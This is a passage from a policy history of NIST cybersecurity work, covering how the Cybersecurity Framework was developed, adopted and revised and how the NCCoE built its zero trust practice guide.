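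A Profile is an organisation's own selection from the Core. Suppose a water company has a complete list of its office computers but no list of the controllers that run its pumps. It would record this in its Current Profile. If its managers decide they need a full inventory, they put that in the Target Profile, and the difference between the two Profiles becomes a task for the engineers. The company can also use a Target Profile to tell a supplier, such as a cloud provider, what security it expects. A contract could then make the Profile binding.

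The August draft did not supply ready-made Target Profiles or require a particular tier, so a company that sets itself a low target can meet it without becoming much safer. The Profiles are still useful to managers who want to improve, because they turn a vague worry about cybersecurity into a list of specific shortcomings. But an outsider who learns that a company has reached its Target Profile knows little without reading it.

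Unlike the cipher competition, the framework did not require NIST to choose a winner. If two industries preferred different standards for making an inventory, NIST could list both.

### The preliminary version and the final text

NIST published a preliminary version for formal comment on 29 October, instead of 10 October as planned, and gave people 45 days to respond. During this period it held the fifth workshop, at North Carolina State University in Raleigh on 14–15 November, with sessions on small and medium-sized businesses and on how organisations could use the framework.

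The comment period closed on 13 December. NIST had received 202 submissions, which it broke down into nearly 2,500 comments and summarised in its fourth *Update* (2014). Most commenters supported the way NIST had organised the Core. Many were confused about what the Tiers were for and how they related to the Profiles, a complaint people had already made in Dallas. A significant number wanted the text to stress throughout that the framework was voluntary. Commenters also wanted the text to make clear that the references were examples and that companies could use others.

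NIST released version 1.0 on 12 February 2014. The official notice, *Cybersecurity Framework* (2014), describes the framework as consistent with the federal policy of preferring voluntary consensus standards. That description fits the framework, whose text NIST wrote itself, less well than it fits most of the standards the framework cites.

NIST reports in its history of the framework that it reflects input from over 3,000 workshop attendees and 15,000 comments, but does not break down either total. The Pittsburgh workshop had room for only 500 people, so the attendance figure probably includes people who watched online or counts repeat attendees more than once. NIST also reports "over 200 comments" for the final consultation, apparently because it counts each submission as one comment. As with the smart grid panel's membership, such large numbers are evidence of interest more than agreement.

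### The privacy appendix

Protecting a computer network can involve monitoring what people do on it and sharing the results, so the order required a method for protecting privacy and civil liberties. The order based these protections on the Fair Information Practice Principles, a long-standing set of principles for collecting, using and disclosing personal data.

NIST had trouble with this requirement from the start. About half of the RFI answers discussed privacy, but NIST did not find enough in them to satisfy the order. The July outline asked for suggestions because the subject lacked standards, and participants in San Diego told NIST to consult privacy specialists. The August draft explained that the principles set out how to treat personal data, but no standard described how to put them into practice, so it was hard to tell whether an organisation's methods worked. It also said that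 companies tended to write their privacy policies to protect themselves from lawsuits and bad publicity, when the aim should have been to reduce harm to individuals.

NIST could not collect a suitable method from industry, so it wrote an initial one and published it as Appendix B of the August draft. Some commenters then asked NIST to do more to incorporate the principles named in the order, and it expanded the appendix in the October version.

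By November the appendix had become one of the main points of dispute. Participants in Raleigh disagreed about whether it should describe the privacy protection companies ought to aim for or stay closer to what most already did. NIST's third *Update* (2013) reported that they also failed to agree on how specific the method should be, and on whether to keep it separate or build it into the Core.

According to the fourth *Update*, "stakeholders" had already proposed an alternative method, which participants discussed in public at the Raleigh workshop. A footnote links to a submission of 5 December from Harriet Pearson, a partner at the law firm Hogan Lovells. In January NIST announced that its own method had too little support and that it would use the alternative. Many commenters had objected that Appendix B did not reflect "consensus private sector practices" and might discourage companies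 from using the framework. NIST put the replacement in the section on how to use the framework and described it as a way to incorporate "general privacy principles", and Appendix B became a glossary in NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Version 1.0* (2014).

There was a reasonable case for this decision. NIST could not make anyone use the framework, so an appendix that put companies off would have reduced the gains in security without doing much for privacy. NIST also lacked good evidence that its own method worked, and requiring some agreement in industry is one way to prevent an agency from presenting an untested idea as good practice. NIST continued to work on privacy after the decision, and its *Framework Development Archive* records two workshops on privacy engineering later in 2014.

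The test was circular. NIST wrote the appendix because companies had no common practice that met the order's requirement, then withdrew it because it did not match common practice. Under this test, guidance can never be demanding on a subject where industry has done too little. The people who predicted that companies would avoid the framework also had an interest in saying so, and nobody tested the prediction.

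A company loses money when criminals break into its systems, so it has some reason to find out which defences work. Common security practice is therefore a useful guide, even though a company may spend too little on preventing attacks that mainly harm its customers. When a company mishandles personal data, most of the harm falls on other people, so common practice may show only what was cheap or legally safe. NIST's August draft had made much the same criticism of company privacy policies. Industry consensus was a poor way to decide how much privacy protection people should get, though it was a sensible way to choose an inventory standard.

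Many commenters had also suggested integrating privacy fully into the Core, which might have given it more prominence than an appendix, so not all opponents of Appendix B wanted weaker protection. But they agreed more on what to remove than on what should replace it, and NIST could most easily defend the least demanding option as a consensus.

### What counted as adoption

The participants in Raleigh also asked what it would mean to "adopt" the framework. The framework has no pass mark, so they wanted to know whether a company would have to take particular steps and have someone confirm them.

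NIST proposed a definition of adoption in its third *Update*. An organisation adopts the framework when it uses the framework as "a key part of its systematic process" for identifying, assessing, prioritising "and/or" communicating its cybersecurity risks, its current efforts to deal with them and the further steps it needs to take. The "and/or" made this definition very broad, since a company could count as an adopter if it used the framework only to explain its risks to the board. The definition did not require any improvement in security or any outside check.

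After the workshop, NIST reported "general consensus" on the definition. Six weeks later, after reading the written comments, it said the definition was "not an area of consensus". Many commenters wanted to include it, but others proposed alternatives, and several preferred to leave the details to supporting material. Workshop attendees are not necessarily typical of those who send comments, and it is easier to go along with a definition in a meeting than to endorse it in writing.

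The disagreement makes estimates of how many organisations use the framework hard to compare. Without an accepted definition of use, one survey can count companies that have read the framework and taken a few ideas from it, while another counts only those that have built their security programme around it.

### EPIC's question about the NSA

The Dual_EC scandal broke while NIST was drafting the framework. In its 13 December comment on the preliminary version, the privacy group EPIC asked NIST to disclose the full extent of the NSA's involvement.

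EPIC based its argument on the NSA's record and did not claim to know that the agency had influenced the text. It cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s government encryption device that would have given officials access to private communications. It also quoted the 2009 resignation letter of Rod Beckstrom, then director of the National Cybersecurity Center, who wrote that the NSA dominated most national work on cybersecurity. In its April comments on the RFI, before the scandal, EPIC had accepted that the government might need the NSA's expertise but said that the agency should not control civilian cybersecurity covertly.

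A weakness would have been harder to hide in the framework than in an encryption standard. Anyone can read ID.AM-1 and judge whether an inventory is a good idea without trusting whoever proposed it. The greater risk was a weakness in the documents the framework recommended, or a quiet decision to leave something out. Disclosure would have helped people assess both. NIST's January summary of the main themes in the comments does not mention the NSA.

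EPIC also complained that the preliminary version had not addressed its earlier recommendations. Some of these were outside NIST's remit, such as urging Congress to put privacy protections into any new cybersecurity law. But EPIC praised NIST for involving privacy groups from the start and welcomed the preliminary version's safeguards against collecting, using and keeping too much personal data. A month later NIST announced that it would drop Appendix B, so other commenters had probably persuaded it to remove some of what EPIC had welcomed.

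### The plan to give the framework away

NIST intended to run the framework only temporarily. At the first workshop, Gallagher had asked what kind of governance would allow industry to keep the lead. In December 2013 NIST said its plans for future work would cover the "eventual transition of ownership to industry", and the following month it said it would remain the "convener" only until it could pass the document to a non-government organisation. It was considering another workshop within four to six months, partly to discuss long-term governance.

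Handing the framework to a private owner would have been consistent with the claim that it belonged to industry. It would also have raised the question of who would pay, as it had for the smart grid panel. The new owner would have had to persuade companies that it was not favouring its own members or products, which was easier for NIST because it had nothing to sell.

The handover did not happen as planned. In December 2014 Congress passed the Cybersecurity Enhancement Act, which directed NIST to support voluntary, industry-led cybersecurity standards for critical infrastructure "on an ongoing basis". NIST later said the act had "reaffirmed" its involvement and approach. A year after the act passed, NIST was still asking the public how to govern the framework in the long term, and in 2024 it published version 2.0 itself.

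## Who used the Cybersecurity Framework, and whether it reduced risk

Many organisations adopted the Cybersecurity Framework after 2014, and over the next decade federal agencies, state legislatures and business customers gave others reasons to follow it. It is much less clear whether the framework made anyone safer, because the evidence can't separate its effect from other changes in those years. NIST proposed a section on measurement in 2017, but companies objected that regulators might use it to grade them.

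### How many organisations used it

The best-known estimate of the Cybersecurity Framework's use came from the research firm Gartner, which put it at 30 percent of US organisations in 2015 and forecast 50 percent by 2020. Choi cites a 2023 law review article by Scott Shackelford, Anne Boustead and Christos Makridis that called it the dominant framework among small and medium-sized businesses. Small businesses may still have struggled to use it well. NIST's *Analysis of Cybersecurity Framework RFI Responses* (2016), which summarises 105 responses to a request for information, quotes respondents who said that smaller companies needed more guidance and often lacked the staff to carry out a security strategy.

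Each critical infrastructure sector has a lead federal agency, such as the Department of Energy for energy companies, that could have measured use of the framework. In February 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that none of the lead agencies had measured how far companies in their sectors had adopted it. Two years later GAO found that most of them still had no method for doing so. Adoption was harder to measure because the framework was voluntary and companies usually didn't have to answer questions about it.

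Even a complete survey would have needed a definition of using the framework. The health-care providers in one group that responded to NIST in 2016 used it to score the maturity of their security, although NIST had said it was not designed for that. Another respondent reported that electric utilities widely used a separate scoring system, C2M2, and that the energy sector had guidance on combining it with the framework. A utility that combined the two could reasonably answer yes or no when asked whether it used the NIST framework.

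Choi goes further and argues that adoption means almost nothing, because the framework rules out so little that any organisation can call itself an adopter without changing what it does. Choi is right about the label, but some companies did use the framework to decide what to fix. The adoption figures don't separate these companies from those that only wrote down their existing practices, so they are better evidence that the framework's vocabulary spread than that security improved.

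### How a voluntary document became expected

The Cybersecurity Enhancement Act of 2014 made NIST's role permanent without making the framework mandatory. According to NIST's *Initial Analysis of Responses to Request for Comment (RFC) on Cybersecurity Framework* (2017), the act expanded NIST's duties to include developing risk frameworks "for voluntary use" by the owners and operators of critical infrastructure.

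The framework stopped being voluntary for federal agencies in May 2017, when President Trump signed Executive Order 13800 and required them to use it to manage their own risks. This was a smaller change than it appears, because agencies already had to manage risk under the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 (FISMA), and Choi points out that the framework closely resembles the guidance NIST had written for that law. In 2016, one respondent had asked NIST to align the two so that security vendors could compete for public and private customers with the same products.

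Private companies had both legal and commercial reasons to use the framework. Ohio's 2018 law offered a defence against lawsuits to businesses that followed a recognised framework. Shackelford and his co-authors found that state laws that try to define "reasonable" cybersecurity seem to be converging on some combination of the NIST framework and a list of 20 security controls from the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit. In 2017 a trade group told NIST that some companies had also begun looking at how to extend the framework to their suppliers. A supplier that refuses to use it may lose the contract even if no law requires it to comply.

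Many users told NIST in 2016 that they already had to plan their security programmes around regulation, and they warned against adding more. A commenter in 2017 explained how a regulator could make the framework compulsory without passing a rule, by publishing "guidance" that corporate lawyers would tell their clients to treat as a requirement. The law firm alert of 2015 had told companies to expect something similar.

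When companies are expected to meet a standard that isn't clear, they can become too cautious to act. One health-care respondent wrote that regulators interpreted the framework differently, and that providers had no legal protection for good-faith efforts. As a result, some providers thought it safer to do nothing than to take a step that a regulator might later call wrong. Charlotte Tschider, a legal scholar whom Choi cites, argues that flexible standards also make it very difficult for a court to tell whether a company's security was reasonable.

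### Why NIST never handed it over

In early 2014 NIST still planned to pass the framework to a non-government organisation. In December 2015 it asked for views on who should run the framework in the long term, and most of those who addressed the subject wanted NIST to keep it, at least for the time being. Respondents praised the open process NIST had used and called a transfer premature. One wanted the private sector to govern the framework eventually, but with NIST keeping "one hand on the wheel".

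The respondents who opposed a new owner gave mostly practical reasons. The framework was free, but a company would need to make a profit and a non-profit would need funding, so either might start charging for it. Small firms would then be the first to stop using it. An international standards body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) would give the framework more weight abroad, but one respondent estimated that ISO takes about five years to produce a standard, which is a long time in cybersecurity. Others worried that a new owner would listen less or favour some members over others.

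NIST published version 1.1 in April 2018 and version 2.0 in February 2024, and it still owns the framework. Companies had described the framework as industry's own work, but they preferred that the government maintain and pay for it. This was sensible, since the smart grid panel had already faced the question of who would pay once government funding stopped.

### The dispute over measurement in version 1.1

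NIST published a draft of version 1.1 on 10 January 2017. One popular addition was a set of outcomes on supply-chain risks, meaning the risks a company takes on from its vendors and other partners. A trade group said it had earlier advised NIST to leave the subject out because the industry had no agreed international standards for it. By 2017 several commenters thought the standards had matured enough to include it. NIST had also built the original framework around subjects that other documents already supported.

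The other large addition was a section called "Measuring and Demonstrating Cybersecurity". President Obama's 2013 order had called for guidance on measuring how well organisations carried out the framework, but version 1.0 contained little. The new section defined terms for different kinds of measurement and discussed how they related to the framework's parts.

NIST received 129 responses to the draft, some of them on behalf of many organisations. Many thought measurement was important and wanted NIST to develop the section further. But commenters objected to the draft for very different reasons:

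- Some found it confusing. One group said small operators might give up on the framework altogether.
- Some doubted that the science was ready. They said there was no consensus on metrics, and that until someone had validated a method of comparing firms, a company should compare itself only with its own past.
- Some feared the consequences of good measurements. They warned of "mandatory or quasi-mandatory compliance regimes", of leaks of sensitive information, and of regulators treating an audit as something the framework had approved.

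NIST could have answered the first objection by rewriting the section and the second by funding research. The third would become more serious as the measurements improved, because accurate comparisons between companies are more useful to regulators. Several commenters therefore asked NIST to say that the measurements were only for a company's internal use, and one proposed renaming the section "Self-Assessment".

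Some companies disagreed. One commenter complained that the framework lacked any independent way to measure whether a control had reduced a company's risk at a reasonable cost. Another asked for sample measures of effectiveness for each control. NIST had published percentages for its main themes in 2013, but this time it did not say how many responses took each position, so it is hard to judge how widespread the opposition was.

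NIST prepared questions on each theme for a workshop that May. One was how organisations could work with their regulators "to set cybersecurity expectations and avoid regulation". This was odd for a government agency to ask, because it implied that avoiding regulation was a shared goal. The final version of the section is titled "Self-Assessing Cybersecurity Risk with the Framework", which is close to what the commenter had proposed.

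The episode resembles the removal of the privacy appendix in 2014. In both cases the order had asked for something that industry did not already do, and NIST drafted it and then softened it after companies objected. The objections to measurement had more technical merit, because security metrics were immature and a bad score can lead a company to spend money on whatever improves the score. But a framework that discourages comparison between companies makes it harder to develop and test a better measure.

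Requests for firmer requirements had similar results. In 2016 one respondent suggested a new outcome under which organisations would protect logins with more than one factor, such as a password and a code sent to a phone. Version 1.1 added an outcome on authentication, but it gives both single-factor and multi-factor methods as examples and says the choice should depend on the risk. An organisation that judges the risk to be low can satisfy it with passwords alone.

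### What version 2.0 changed

Version 2.0 included two changes that companies had been suggesting for years. In 2016 a respondent suggested making governance more visible, perhaps as a sixth function, because the outcomes on policies and responsibilities were scattered through the Core. NIST added that function, Govern, which covers how an organisation sets its priorities and directs the other five functions. In 2017 commenters asked NIST to drop "critical infrastructure" from the title, since businesses of all kinds were using the document. The new title is *The NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0*.

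These changes widened the audience and gave senior managers more to do, but they did not add a minimum standard. Melanie Teplinsky, whom Choi cites, reviewed the draft in 2023 and thought it was unlikely to fundamentally improve the nation's cybersecurity. In her view, voluntary compliance had largely failed to produce effective security. Business groups viewed the voluntary approach more favorably. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce told NIST in 2022 that "broad swaths" of the business community supported the framework.

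### Whether it reduced harm

There is very little evidence that the framework reduced attacks, and support from business does not show that it did. GAO found in 2020 that the lead agencies had not collected and reported improvements from the framework's use across their sectors. Choi writes that there is no clear evidence linking failure to follow a NIST framework with worse outcomes, but he says this in passing, without presenting a review of studies, so the finding is weaker than it sounds. Companies that used the framework had much the same complaint. One told NIST in 2016 that there was no way to communicate how or why the framework worked in practice.

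The available figures concern FISMA, the law for federal agencies that uses a similar approach. Choi cites critics who point to a rise of more than 1,120 percent in security incidents between the 2006 and 2014 fiscal years. This is weak evidence about whether FISMA worked, because attackers became more active in those years and agencies may have become better at noticing and reporting attacks. There is also no comparison group to show how many incidents there would have been without the law.

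A study of the Cybersecurity Framework would face the same difficulties. Detect is one of the framework's functions, so a company that follows it well may record more incidents than a competitor that fails to notice them. Companies that adopt a framework are also likely to have larger security budgets and managers who are more interested in security, which would reduce their losses anyway. And since the framework mostly refers to other people's standards, a researcher would need to know whether a company would have used those standards without it. To isolate the framework's effect, the researcher would have to follow similar companies before and after some of them adopted it, and count losses from a source that did not depend on each company's own monitoring.

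Data on whether the framework reduced risk are hard to get because companies have good reasons to keep quiet. Respondents in 2016 said that fear of liability was the main thing that stopped them from sharing their experience, and that firms in a competitive market had little incentive to tell rivals what they had learned from failure. None of the evidence above isolates the framework's effect, so its popularity doesn't prove that the method works. The framework may still have reduced risk, because many of the practices it lists are sensible. A company without an inventory of its computers, for example, will struggle to protect them.

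### Choi's case against relying on NIST

Choi's article is aimed at lawmakers who want to treat compliance with a NIST document as proof that a company took reasonable care. He makes three arguments, which he calls self-governance frameworks, historical record and institutional competence.

The first is that the framework leaves every important choice to the organisation it is supposed to guide. His example is RS.MI-3, an outcome in version 1.1 that an organisation achieves by either fixing a newly discovered weakness or documenting it as an accepted risk, even if the weakness is serious. The framework refers the reader to three controls in NIST's catalogue, which leave the organisation to set its own measures and deadlines.

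Choi considers several explanations for why an agency known for precise measurement would write so vaguely. He prefers a simple one, that presidents have given NIST a task it knows it cannot do, and a framework lets it publish something quickly while leaving the hard parts open. NIST might instead be holding back to avoid stifling a new technology, but it has studied software for more than fifty years. Federal policy also prefers private standards, and software companies may have exaggerated the technical obstacles to avoid stricter ones. Choi gives this explanation less weight because the policy has exceptions and NIST's software standards were already vague when the agency had the most influence.

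He cites the historical record as evidence that NIST cannot do it. In the early years, a new computing standard took an average of three years if NIST wrote it alone and five if it worked with an outside body. Standards on broader subjects achieved less. When NIST tried to standardise how programmers document their software, projects varied so much that the standard left documentation to be decided separately for each one. For software testing, NIST could list the types of test but recommend little more than that each vendor should have a testing plan.

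Finally, Choi argues that another agency would do no better. Unlike a court, an agency can gather experts and turn what they agree on into a uniform rule, but this doesn't work if the experts disagree. His examples are the Department of Defense and the Food and Drug Administration, which both had powers that NIST lacks. In 1987 the Department of Defense required its programmers to use Ada, a language it had developed to improve the quality of code. Many projects ignored or manipulated the rules on exemptions, and the department dropped the requirement in 1997. The Food and Drug Administration, which has to approve medical devices before they go on sale, published a draft policy on software in 1987 and withdrew it, unfinished, in 2005.

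Choi makes a strong case against using the framework as a legal standard of care, but his broader claim, that nobody can set useful minimum standards for software, goes further than his evidence. Ada and the documentation standards were attempts to govern how people write software in general, and a security rule can be much narrower. Choi praises the programmes that certified COBOL compilers and encryption products, which worked because they tested one component against a definite specification. Derek Bambauer and Teplinsky have proposed another narrow approach, which Choi mentions, that would make developers automatically liable for certain defined worst practices. Experts may be able to agree that some practices are unacceptable even if they disagree about the best way to build software.

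The dispute over version 1.1 also supports the explanation based on private power more than Choi allows. Some commenters said measurement was premature, which fits his view that the science is missing. But others asked NIST to state that metrics were not a tool for comparing organisations, and they would have had reason to ask for that even if the metrics were good. Lack of knowledge and commercial pressure probably both kept the framework vague.

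### The case for flexible rules

Much of the case for a flexible framework follows from Choi's own premises. If experts disagree about good practice, a uniform standard would force many organisations to follow advice that may be wrong for them. A hospital, a bank and a dam have different systems and different things to lose. Cary Coglianese, whom Choi cites, argues that rules based on measured performance work badly when companies differ widely and the regulator can't measure the results. He adds that companies may manipulate whatever the regulator does measure. Choi partly agrees, and advises lawmakers to leave room for self-governance and unusual practices.

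A flexible rule can also have penalties. *Enlightened Regulatory Capture* (Thaw, 2014) studies one such rule, the Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), which requires health-care organisations to protect patients' data. Like the Cybersecurity Framework, the rule lets each organisation write its own security plan, and it adjusts what the plan must cover to the organisation's size and complexity. Unlike the Framework, it requires organisations to have a plan and follow it. An organisation that never carries out a proper risk assessment has broken the law, even though the law does not dictate what the assessment should conclude.

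Thaw is mainly interested in how the rule was made. Congress required the health department to consult an advisory committee, the National Committee on Vital and Health Statistics, and industry had a 4–3 majority on the relevant subcommittee. Regulatory capture usually means that companies gain control of a regulator and use it against the public interest, but by Thaw's account the members produced a strong rule that imposed costs on their own employers.

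Thaw offers several reasons. Health-care companies exchange patient records, so careful companies had reason to want rules for partners whose carelessness could expose everyone's data. The members also expected that, if they failed, the states would write conflicting rules. The independent experts on the committee were mostly university researchers with secure jobs, and everyone would have noticed if industry had outvoted them to protect itself. Thaw generalises from this to five conditions under which capture may serve the public, but the Cybersecurity Framework met few of them.

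| Thaw's condition | HIPAA Security Rule | Cybersecurity Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Participants know that their work will become the rule | The law required the department to consult the committee, and members saw themselves as writing law | NIST decided the text, and no company had to follow it |
| Participants or their industry lose something if the process fails | Conflicting state rules and insecure partners | Congress might have passed a law instead |
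| A majority can decide, so no one has a veto | Yes | There were no votes, but NIST dropped a privacy method that had too little support |
| Experts with less at stake have guaranteed places | Yes, by law | Experts could attend, but had no reserved places |
| Participants have a motive beyond their own interests | Membership was an honour that carried a public duty | Anyone could attend a workshop |

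Thaw derived his five conditions from a single case and does not claim that all of them are necessary. His evidence, which comes from committee transcripts and interviews with security chiefs, is mostly about attitudes. The chiefs showed more commitment to the HIPAA rule than people in other industries showed to theirs. He also quotes testimony to the committee from the insurer United HealthCare, which had an incentive to sound responsible in public. The article shows that people in the industry accepted the rule, not that patients' data became safer. In another article, which Choi quotes, Thaw acknowledged that regulators judge security by whether organisations follow certain practices because it is so hard to prove that an attack would otherwise have happened.

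His first condition still helps show what the Cybersecurity Framework lacked. The members of the health committee could not assume that a weak text would leave their companies free to do as they liked, because they expected the result to become law and feared what the states would do without it. A company at one of NIST's workshops had much less to lose from a vague text, because it could easily follow an undemanding framework and ignore one that was too demanding.

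## How the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence turns standards into working systems

A company that accepts NIST's security advice still has to buy products and make them work together. To check who is asking for a file before granting access, for example, it needs identity software, laptops and file servers, which may all come from different makers. In February 2012, a year before the order that led to the Cybersecurity Framework, NIST founded the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) to get commercial products working together in a laboratory and publish the instructions. Its guides are detailed enough for organisations to copy, but it is hard to tell how many have done so.

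### Partners and staff

NIST founded the centre with the state of Maryland and Montgomery County, where NIST has its main campus. Maryland had both an economic and a security interest in it. At a ceremony in April 2013, described in NIST's *Industry Partners Join the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence*, Governor Martin O'Malley said the centre would help the state's cybersecurity industry grow. Senator Barbara Mikulski of Maryland, who chaired the Senate committee on federal spending, spoke of new jobs.

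The ceremony marked the signing of the first 11 standing partners, including Cisco, Intel, Microsoft and Symantec, which promised equipment, software and staff. NIST had set out the terms six months earlier in a Federal Register notice, *National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE)* (2012). Only US companies could apply, and agreements would normally last three years. NIST would accept a proposal if it was feasible, fitted the centre's mission and could improve security practice. Many of the first partners sold security products, so the centre depended from the start on companies with an interest in which products it used.

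NIST's plan for staffing the centre partly addressed this problem. In a press release carried by Dark Reading (2013) a week after the ceremony, NIST said it would sponsor a federally funded research and development centre, which a non-profit runs for the government. The non-profit would do much of the engineering, manage joint projects and run the building, while federal staff kept overall control. NIST argued that a non-profit would not favour any company or product.

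NIST shares the work with the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that runs research centres of this kind, and with technology companies. A recent guide, *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (Borchert, Howell and colleagues, 2025), has five authors from NIST, ten from MITRE and more than 70 from the companies whose products it describes.

### From a problem to a signed agreement

The zero trust project, which produced that guide, shows how the centre works. A zero trust network checks every request for access, even from users and devices already inside it. Older networks put most of their protection at the edge, so an attacker who got past the firewall could often move around freely.

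| Date | Step in the zero trust project |
|---|---|
| Late 2018 | NIST begins work on zero trust with the council of federal chief information officers |
| November 2019 | The NCCoE and the council hold a technical meeting with vendors and users |
| March 2020 | NIST publishes a draft project description for comment |
| 11 August 2020 | NIST publishes SP 800-207, its general guideline on zero trust |
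| October 2020 | NIST publishes the final project description and invites companies to take part |
| 9 August 2022 | NIST releases the first part of the practice guide as a draft |
| 10 June 2025 | NIST publishes the final guide, SP 1800-35 |

The NCCoE starts a project by choosing a problem. Its draft project portfolio (NCCoE, 2026) gives four criteria: the problem should matter nationally, the work should build on NIST's own standards and expertise, the problem should be a practical one that the centre can address with commercial technology, and companies should keep raising it. Zero trust easily met the last criterion. According to the NCCoE's project page, *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, researchers had been discussing it with agencies and companies for about two years before the call for participants.

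The centre then writes a project description, which sets out what it wants to build and which components it needs. It publishes a draft for comment, which is the public's main chance to influence the design before the centre chooses its participants. NIST released the draft of *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (Kerman, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) in March 2020 and extended the comment period by a month, to 14 May. The final version, published in October, included changes made in response to the comments.

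On 21 October 2020 NIST invited companies to join its zero trust project through a Federal Register notice, *National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) Zero Trust Cybersecurity* (2020). Each company had to send a letter of interest saying which of the listed components it could supply, and it could offer only products already on sale. NIST would accept complete letters in the order they arrived, within each category of component, until it had as many companies as it needed. NIST also checks whether each offer meets the project's technical requirements, according to the NCCoE's *Collaborate with Us*.

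Standing partners got no priority for the zero trust project. The 2012 terms would have given them priority for equipment they already kept at the centre and for components that worked with it. Dropping this rule made the project fairer to newcomers, though a company that follows the centre's work closely is still more likely to reply early.

Accepted companies sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), which allows NIST to share staff and equipment with them but not to pay them. In the zero trust project, each company had to give the other teams access to its experts and product interfaces, help plan the demonstrations, and train NIST staff to run its products. NIST supplied the laboratory, the computers and technical support.

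The NCCoE first announced 18 vendors, including Amazon Web Services, Cisco, IBM, Microsoft and Okta. Six more joined later, among them Google Cloud and Ping Identity, for a total of 24. Natalia Martin, then the centre's acting director, described "an overwhelming response from the vendor community".

### Building the systems

The team started with an empty laboratory and created four imaginary companies, each with its own network. One had a branch office, and all four could use a simulated coffee shop with public Wi-Fi. Borchert and colleagues first gave each company the kind of network it might have had before zero trust, then added the new protections in stages.

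Suppose an employee in a coffee shop tries to open a company database. A component called the policy enforcement point controls the connection, and another, the policy engine, decides whether to allow it. The engine can base this decision on who the employee is, what their job is, whether the laptop is up to date and how sensitive the data are. If it allows the request, a third component, the policy administrator, sets up the session. The engine keeps checking during the session and can end it, for example if the laptop no longer meets the company's rules.

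Each stage of the project used more complicated technology than the last. The "crawl" stage protected only resources on the company's premises, mainly with the kinds of identity and device-security products many companies already have. The "run" stage added cloud services and detection of new devices. Later systems could divide a network into small protected segments, set up connections only after approving them, or deliver network security as a cloud service.

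The result was 19 working systems, which the centre calls builds. The number of suppliers varies widely from build to build. The first build for the first imaginary company combined products from ten vendors, with Okta and Ivanti supplying the policy engines. A later build for the third company came mostly from Microsoft, with additions from three other vendors. A security manager can therefore look for a build that resembles what their organisation already owns.

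Putting the products together also tests the advice. Someone writing guidance can recommend that two products exchange information about a suspicious laptop without knowing whether they can, but engineers will find out when they have to connect them. The notice to vendors offered, as a benefit, the knowledge that their products worked with those of other participants.

### What a reader can do with the guide

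The centre publishes its results as free practice guides in NIST's SP 1800 series. The guides include lists of materials, configuration files and other details readers need to set up a similar system. An organisation can copy a whole build or take only the parts it lacks. The zero trust guide, for example, has a 55-page overview and a much longer web version with instructions for each build.

The zero trust guide also gives the results of demonstrations on each build, in situations such as an employee logging in, a business partner asking for access and a guest using the network. For compliance staff, it links each build's security features to the Cybersecurity Framework and to the controls in SP 800-53. A company that has chosen a target from the framework can use these links to look for technology that would help reach it.

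The guide is less useful to an organisation without security staff. NIST's *Introduction to the Guide* is written for readers who already know some cybersecurity and the basics of zero trust. The project also excluded industrial control systems and internet-connected devices such as sensors. Borchert and colleagues found that some organisations lack even an adequate inventory of their equipment, and they recommend making one first. The Cybersecurity Framework also recommends an inventory, in ID.AM-1, so organisations that buy zero trust products still need to do this basic work.

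The guide sets no requirements for organisations to meet. NIST describes zero trust as a set of principles and says that compliance with it is not an objective. The guide's instructions are far more specific than the framework's outcomes, but they describe example systems, and an organisation with a different system may be just as secure.

### Whether vendors get free advertising

Participants use the guides in their marketing. Two weeks after the zero trust guide came out, AppGate said on its website that it had "played a key role" in the guidance (Campaniello, 2025, *AppGate Contributes to NIST Zero Trust Architecture Guide with Broad Federal Impact*). Forescout, another participant, wrote that the guide "reinforces what Forescout has been saying for years".

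NIST says it does not certify, validate or endorse the products in its guides. It names them to acknowledge the companies and describe the work properly, and warns that they are not necessarily the best available. Readers' own security experts are supposed to choose what suits them. These warnings are clear, but they probably have a limited effect on buyers, because a company choosing between two similar products may well prefer the one in a government guide.

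However, the vendors contributed products and staff time that NIST could not pay for. Advertising is one of the main things they get in return, and without it fewer would probably take part. Usable instructions would also be hard to write without naming the products.

A more serious concern is that the guides may not be candid about the products' weaknesses. In the cipher competition, rivals had reason to expose one another's flaws. Vendors at the centre have to make their products work together and are then listed as joint authors of the guide, so they have good reason to solve technical problems but less reason to publicise a partner's defects. The published demonstration results help because readers can see what each build did, but the vendors helped write the demonstration plans.

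### Whether first come, first served distorts the design

Taking companies in order of arrival protects NIST from accusations of favouritism. If it chose companies by the quality of their products, its claim not to endorse those products would be harder to believe. But the rule favours companies that watch the Federal Register, can prepare a letter quickly and can spare engineers for a long project, which has little to do with how good their products are.

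In the zero trust project, the order in which companies applied may not have mattered much. NIST kept admitting companies after the first 18 and ended up with several vendors whose products overlapped. At least a dozen companies supplied a policy engine for at least one build, so readers can see several approaches to the most important component. It is hard to be more certain without knowing how many vendors NIST turned away.

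Other parts of the builds varied much less. At least 16 of the 19 used certificates from DigiCert, vulnerability scanning from Tenable and a security-testing product from Mandiant. This made the builds easier to set up and compare. It also means that an organisation with another scanner will have to work out for itself how to connect it.

Two other choices probably shaped the design more than the order of arrival did. The first was to use products that could already connect to each other without custom work. This produces systems readers can copy, but it favours companies with large product ranges or established partnerships. It also avoids some of the hardest integration problems, even though Borchert and colleagues list combining products of varying maturity among the main obstacles to zero trust.

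The second was to include every vendor. Borchert and colleagues say they tried to show something from each vendor where possible, and otherwise asked the vendors to work out a solution among themselves. An organisation designing its own network would start from its needs and might decide it did not need several of these products. NIST responds to concerns about the design by saying that no single approach suits every organisation, which is why it offers 19 examples. That is a good reason for variety, but readers still have to decide how much of each build they need.

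### Whether the guides come too late

NIST published the final zero trust guide almost five years after its general guideline on the subject and more than four and a half years after inviting companies to take part. NIST says the team spent four years installing and configuring the systems and fixing problems. By the time the centre announced its vendors, Martin had described zero trust as "a federal cybersecurity mandate", so agencies needed help long before the guide was final.

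The products changed in the meantime. Broadcom bought VMware and then sold the division whose software the centre had installed, which became a company called Omnissa. Microsoft renamed Azure AD, its identity service, as Entra ID, and Tenable renamed one of its products. Borchert and colleagues had to add notes to the guide explaining these changes. New names are a minor nuisance, but an update that changes a product's settings can make detailed instructions wrong.

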